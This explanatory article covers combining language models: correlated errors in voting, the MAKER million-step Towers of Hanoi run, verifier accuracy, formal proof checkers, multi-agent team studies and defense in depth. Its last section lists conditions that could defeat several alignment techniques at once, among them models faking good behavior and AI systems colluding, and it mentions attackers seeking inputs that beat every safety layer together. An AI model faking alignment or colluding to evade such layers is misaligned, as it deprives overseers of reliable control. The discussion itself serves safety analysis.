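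The average correlation between pairs of models' errors can hide questions that every model gets wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 frontier models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one test and 6 of 200 in another, or about 3% in each. Voting among their answers, or routing each question to one model, could therefore score at most about 97%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted far fewer such questions. The average combines many questions on which errors overlap a little with a few that all the models get wrong, so an engineer has to count those few to find the lowest error rate that voting or routing could reach.

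Developers can reduce the overlap somewhat by choosing voters carefully. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared especially diverse groups of models with other groups of similar ability. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but most of the differences were small, such as 0.9 fewer per 100 questions on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. The largest drop was 4.3 per 100, on the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam, where the diverse groups also gave 1.2 fewer right answers and left 5.5 more questions unanswered. So on hard questions, diversity helped mainly by making the voters disagree, which let the system abstain.

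### A million steps without an error

Voting works best against errors that a second attempt would rarely repeat. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) chose a task in which most errors are of this kind, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that tried to solve the whole puzzle alone made a mistake within a few hundred moves.

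The system, called MAKER, treats every move as a separate task:

1. It gives a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, the rules, a strategy for choosing moves, the previous move and the current position. The model has to return the next move and the new position.
2. It discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
3. It collects answers until one of them has three more votes than any other.
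4. It passes the winning position on to the next step.

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. The right answer is then the first to lead by k votes with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

Raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of finishing the puzzle without an error.

| Lead required | 90% of votes right | 99% of votes right | 99.9% of votes right |
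|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 2 votes | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 35% |
| 3 votes | Almost 0% | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | Almost 0% | 98.9% | Almost 100% |
| 8 votes | 98% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

GPT-4.1 mini made an error on the order of once in a thousand short answers, so a lead of three votes was enough. The system completed every move correctly, although the model's error rate was far higher than the horizon formula would allow without voting.

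The total number of votes grows only slightly faster than the number of steps. If a model is right 99% of the time, requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely. A task 99 times as long therefore needs a lead only about one vote larger to keep the same overall chance of error. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total number of votes grows in proportion to s × log(s).

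This holds only if the votes are on small steps. If the system voted on 1,000 moves at a time, it would need several identical and entirely correct sequences. A model that gets 99% of moves right produces an entirely correct sequence of that length about once in 23,000 attempts.

Discarding suspect answers helped mainly by reducing shared errors. When an answer ran past about 700 tokens, the model had usually become confused, and the error rate rose to around 10%. Such answers were too rare to change the average error rate much, but they clustered on particular steps, where a confused model could cast several wrong votes. Without the filter, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than would be expected if errors were independent. Repairing badly formatted answers, which developers often do to avoid waste, made these shared errors more common.

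The filter did not remove every shared error. Step 10,241 took 18 votes, far more than any other. In sample wrong answers, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end and so tried to put disk 13 on top of disk 2. The wrong votes split between two answers, which proposed the same illegal move but different resulting positions, and this made it easier for the right answer to build a lead.

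The puzzle suited this method unusually well:

- Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the model only had to apply it.
- The current position and the previous move contain everything needed to choose the next move.
- Each step has exactly one right answer under the strategy, so code can count identical votes.
- The steps are about equally hard, and the team knew the right answers in advance. It could therefore measure error rates on a sample before paying for the full run. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong twice.

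Few real projects have all these features. In a long programming task, for example, two correct solutions may share no lines, and the hard part may be deciding what the steps are. A short ordinary program can also solve the puzzle, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that voting can make agents reliable at carrying out a known plan, but it provides little evidence about making the plan. In a preliminary follow-up, agents also voted on how to break up multiplication problems. With enough votes, they solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

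### How far to trust a verifier

A vote fails if the right answer is rare, because a more common wrong one will beat it. A verifier can still find the right answer among many attempts, provided it can recognize it. Let p be the share of the generator's answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

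pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The table assumes that the verifier accepts 95% of correct answers.

| Generator's accuracy (p) | f = 10% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 9% | 49% | 91% |

A verifier that accepts one in ten wrong answers works well with a generator that is right half the time. If only 1% of the generator's answers are correct, the same verifier accepts about 99 wrong answers and 9 or 10 right ones out of every 1,000, so about 91% of what it accepts is wrong. Screening for rare diseases has the same problem, because even if only a small share of healthy people test positive, they can outnumber the real cases.

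As with the checked steps described earlier, retrying after a rejection doesn't raise these percentages, and it can lower them when problems differ in difficulty. Suppose the generator is right 50% of the time on half of the problems and 1% of the time on the rest, and f is 10%. With one attempt per problem, 76% of accepted answers are correct. With unlimited attempts, every problem eventually gets an accepted answer, but only 50% of those answers are correct. The system solves about twice as many problems but gives nearly seven times as many wrong answers. Limiting the number of attempts is therefore useful when wrong answers are harmful.

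Reducing f usually helps more than increasing t, because t is already close to its maximum while f can still fall by a large factor. Passing a check multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by t/f, which is 9.5 in the first column of the table. Passing a second, independent check multiplies them by 9.5 again. At 1% accuracy, the second check raises the share of accepted answers that are correct from 9% to 48%. If it accepts exactly the same wrong answers as the first, it does not raise this share.

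When one language model checks another, f depends on how much their errors overlap. In a separate test, Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's responses as the answer key for grading other models. The grader usually overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

For example, suppose a generator and a checker each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, and the checker accepts the generator's answer only if it matches its own. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, 98% of accepted answers are correct. Now suppose the checker is wrong on half of the questions the generator gets wrong, and that when both are wrong, they choose the same option 60% of the time. Then only 92% of accepted answers are correct, so the error rate among them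 is about four times as high.

### Proof checkers

For mathematical proofs, f can be almost zero. A formal proof checker is an ordinary program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones under fixed logical rules. It has no learned parts, and persuasive wording doesn't affect its result. If f is practically zero, almost every accepted proof is correct, however many attempts a weak generator needs to produce one.

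A formal checker also prevents errors from accumulating as a proof gets longer. A language model that reviews a 10,000-step proof and misses one error in ten will probably let some errors through. A formal checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so agents can work on different lemmas (intermediate results) without relying on each other's accuracy.

In 2026 this made very large proofs practical. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. In October, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human-written proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents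 took 24 days and that the work exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, because the checker can't. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, which fits on one line once the whole numbers and their arithmetic are defined. The classification of finite simple groups takes more care, because its statement has to define infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones.

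Most work has no equivalent of a proof checker. Software tests come closest because they don't rely on a model's judgment, but they can accept a program that fails on untested inputs. Checking a business plan or a research proposal usually requires human or model judgment, for which f is higher and often unknown.

### Dividing work among agents

A team of agents can divide a task instead of all doing the same job, as they do in a vote. For example, copies of one model can search for references on different topics. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan tested this example with three OpenAI models and found that some ways of combining the lists produced mixes of topics that no single prompt could.

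Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study from Google and MIT, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- *Independent* agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a *centralized* team, a lead agent hands out subtasks and checks the results.
- In a *decentralized* team, all the agents exchange messages and debate until they agree.
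- A *hybrid* team has a lead agent, but its other agents can also contact each other.

The researchers tried these arrangements with up to nine models on six benchmarks, 260 combinations in all. Single agents and teams had the same prompts, tools and total computing budget. The table gives average success rates for three of the five arrangements.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
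|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Software issues | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Teams did far better in financial analysis, where one agent could read company filings while others looked at news and operations. The centralized team's success rate was 81% higher than the single agent's. In Minecraft planning, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%. For example, a single agent crafted a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the item. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only a third agent's work was needed, and the messages used up computing budget that could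 have gone into planning.

Across all benchmarks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%. Differences of a few points on software issues and command-line tasks mean little, because each combination had only 20 tasks. The total computing budget was also fixed, so a company that gives each of four agents as much computing power as it would give a single agent may see better results from a team.

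The system kept every output from the independent team of agents, including mistakes and contradictions, without taking a vote. The team's poor results are therefore not evidence against voting.

Kim, Gu and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, but their evidence for this threshold is mixed. The threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 later cases. But when they allowed for having only six benchmarks, the term measuring whether extra agents help less on easier tasks was no longer statistically significant. The term that remained significant shows only that systems do better on tasks where a single agent does better. A decentralized team also did slightly better than the single agent on office tasks, where the single agent's success rate was well above the threshold.

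Their formula for choosing an arrangement selected the best one in 87% of test cases similar to its training cases. For three newer models, it always selected the hybrid team, but a centralized or decentralized team was always best. In web research, centralized teams that mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model, while mixed decentralized teams scored about two points higher.

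### What the 17.2 figure measures

The study is best known for the claim that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams only 4.4 times. The first figure can't mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as a single agent. Single agents failed 53% of tasks on average, so a team that failed every task would fail only 1.9 times as often.

The April 2026 version of the paper separates two measures. One of them, *task-level amplification*, is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. The paper puts it at about 1.1 to 1.3, though its average success rates imply slightly lower values.

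| Arrangement | Average success | Failure rate relative to a single agent | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are *trace-level amplification*, an estimate of the extra computation caused by coordination failures, calculated from the tokens in records of the agents' runs. It may be useful for estimating wasted effort, but it is a poor guide to whether a task will succeed. The decentralized team had a higher figure than the centralized one and still succeeded slightly more often. In the study's statistical analysis, trace-level amplification had no significant effect on performance by itself.

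The misreading is understandable, because the paper elsewhere describes the 17.2 as individual mistakes cascading to the final output. The third column is more useful for choosing an arrangement. It shows that independent teams failed about 18% more often than single agents, while the other teams failed about as often as single agents on average, with large gains and losses on particular tasks.

### Layers of safety measures

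AI developers also combine several safety measures in the hope that one will prevent harm if another fails, a strategy known as *defense in depth*. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten measures that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but in 10% of cases if their failures always coincide.

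A rare shared cause can account for nearly all joint failures. Suppose three measures each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.1% of cases. Suppose instead that in 2% of cases some condition gives each measure an 80% chance of failing, and that their failures are otherwise independent. Each measure still fails 10% of the time, but all three fail together in about 1.1% of cases, and the rare condition is present in about 94% of those. Testing each measure alone would not distinguish the two situations.

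Dung and Mai asked which conditions might defeat several alignment techniques, the methods meant to make AI systems behave as people intend. They considered seven:

- *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly.
- *Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF) uses another model's ratings, based on written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong generalization* uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model.
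- *Debate* has two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- *Representation engineering* finds and changes signals inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
- *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals.
- *Iterated amplification* has a person break hard tasks into parts that weaker AI systems can do, then trains a stronger system on the results.

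| Condition | Techniques that may fail |
|---|---|
| Good behavior in training doesn't carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models learn early to fake good behavior | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
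| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehavior | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Developers won't accept the cost | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization fit easily into current training methods, but they share almost all of their weaknesses. Using all three therefore provides much less protection than using three methods with different weaknesses would. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because only the first condition in the table threatens both. Nobody has yet shown that developers can combine these two in a leading model.

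The table records judgments about what could go wrong, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They left three cases undecided, and their text contradicts their table in places, for example on whether collusion threatens iterated amplification. Two techniques that share a weakness might still fail in different cases. The analysis can help in choosing which combinations to test, but it gives no failure rates for the formulas.

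Even measured failure rates may not hold against an attacker, who can search for inputs that defeat every layer at once. The adversary that beat KataGo did this by steering games toward positions that the network evaluated incorrectly throughout the search tree. A fair test of layered defenses therefore has to attack all the layers together and count how often they all fail at once.

Adding a measure with a higher failure rate can sometimes reduce the combined failure rate more, if its failures overlap less with those of existing measures. Suppose an existing filter misses 10% of harmful requests. Adding a filter that misses 5%, all of which the first also misses, would reduce the combined miss rate to 5%. Adding one that misses 20%, independently of the first, would reduce it to 2%. Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often give priority to techniques that fail in different conditions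 from existing ones, even if those techniques fail more often.
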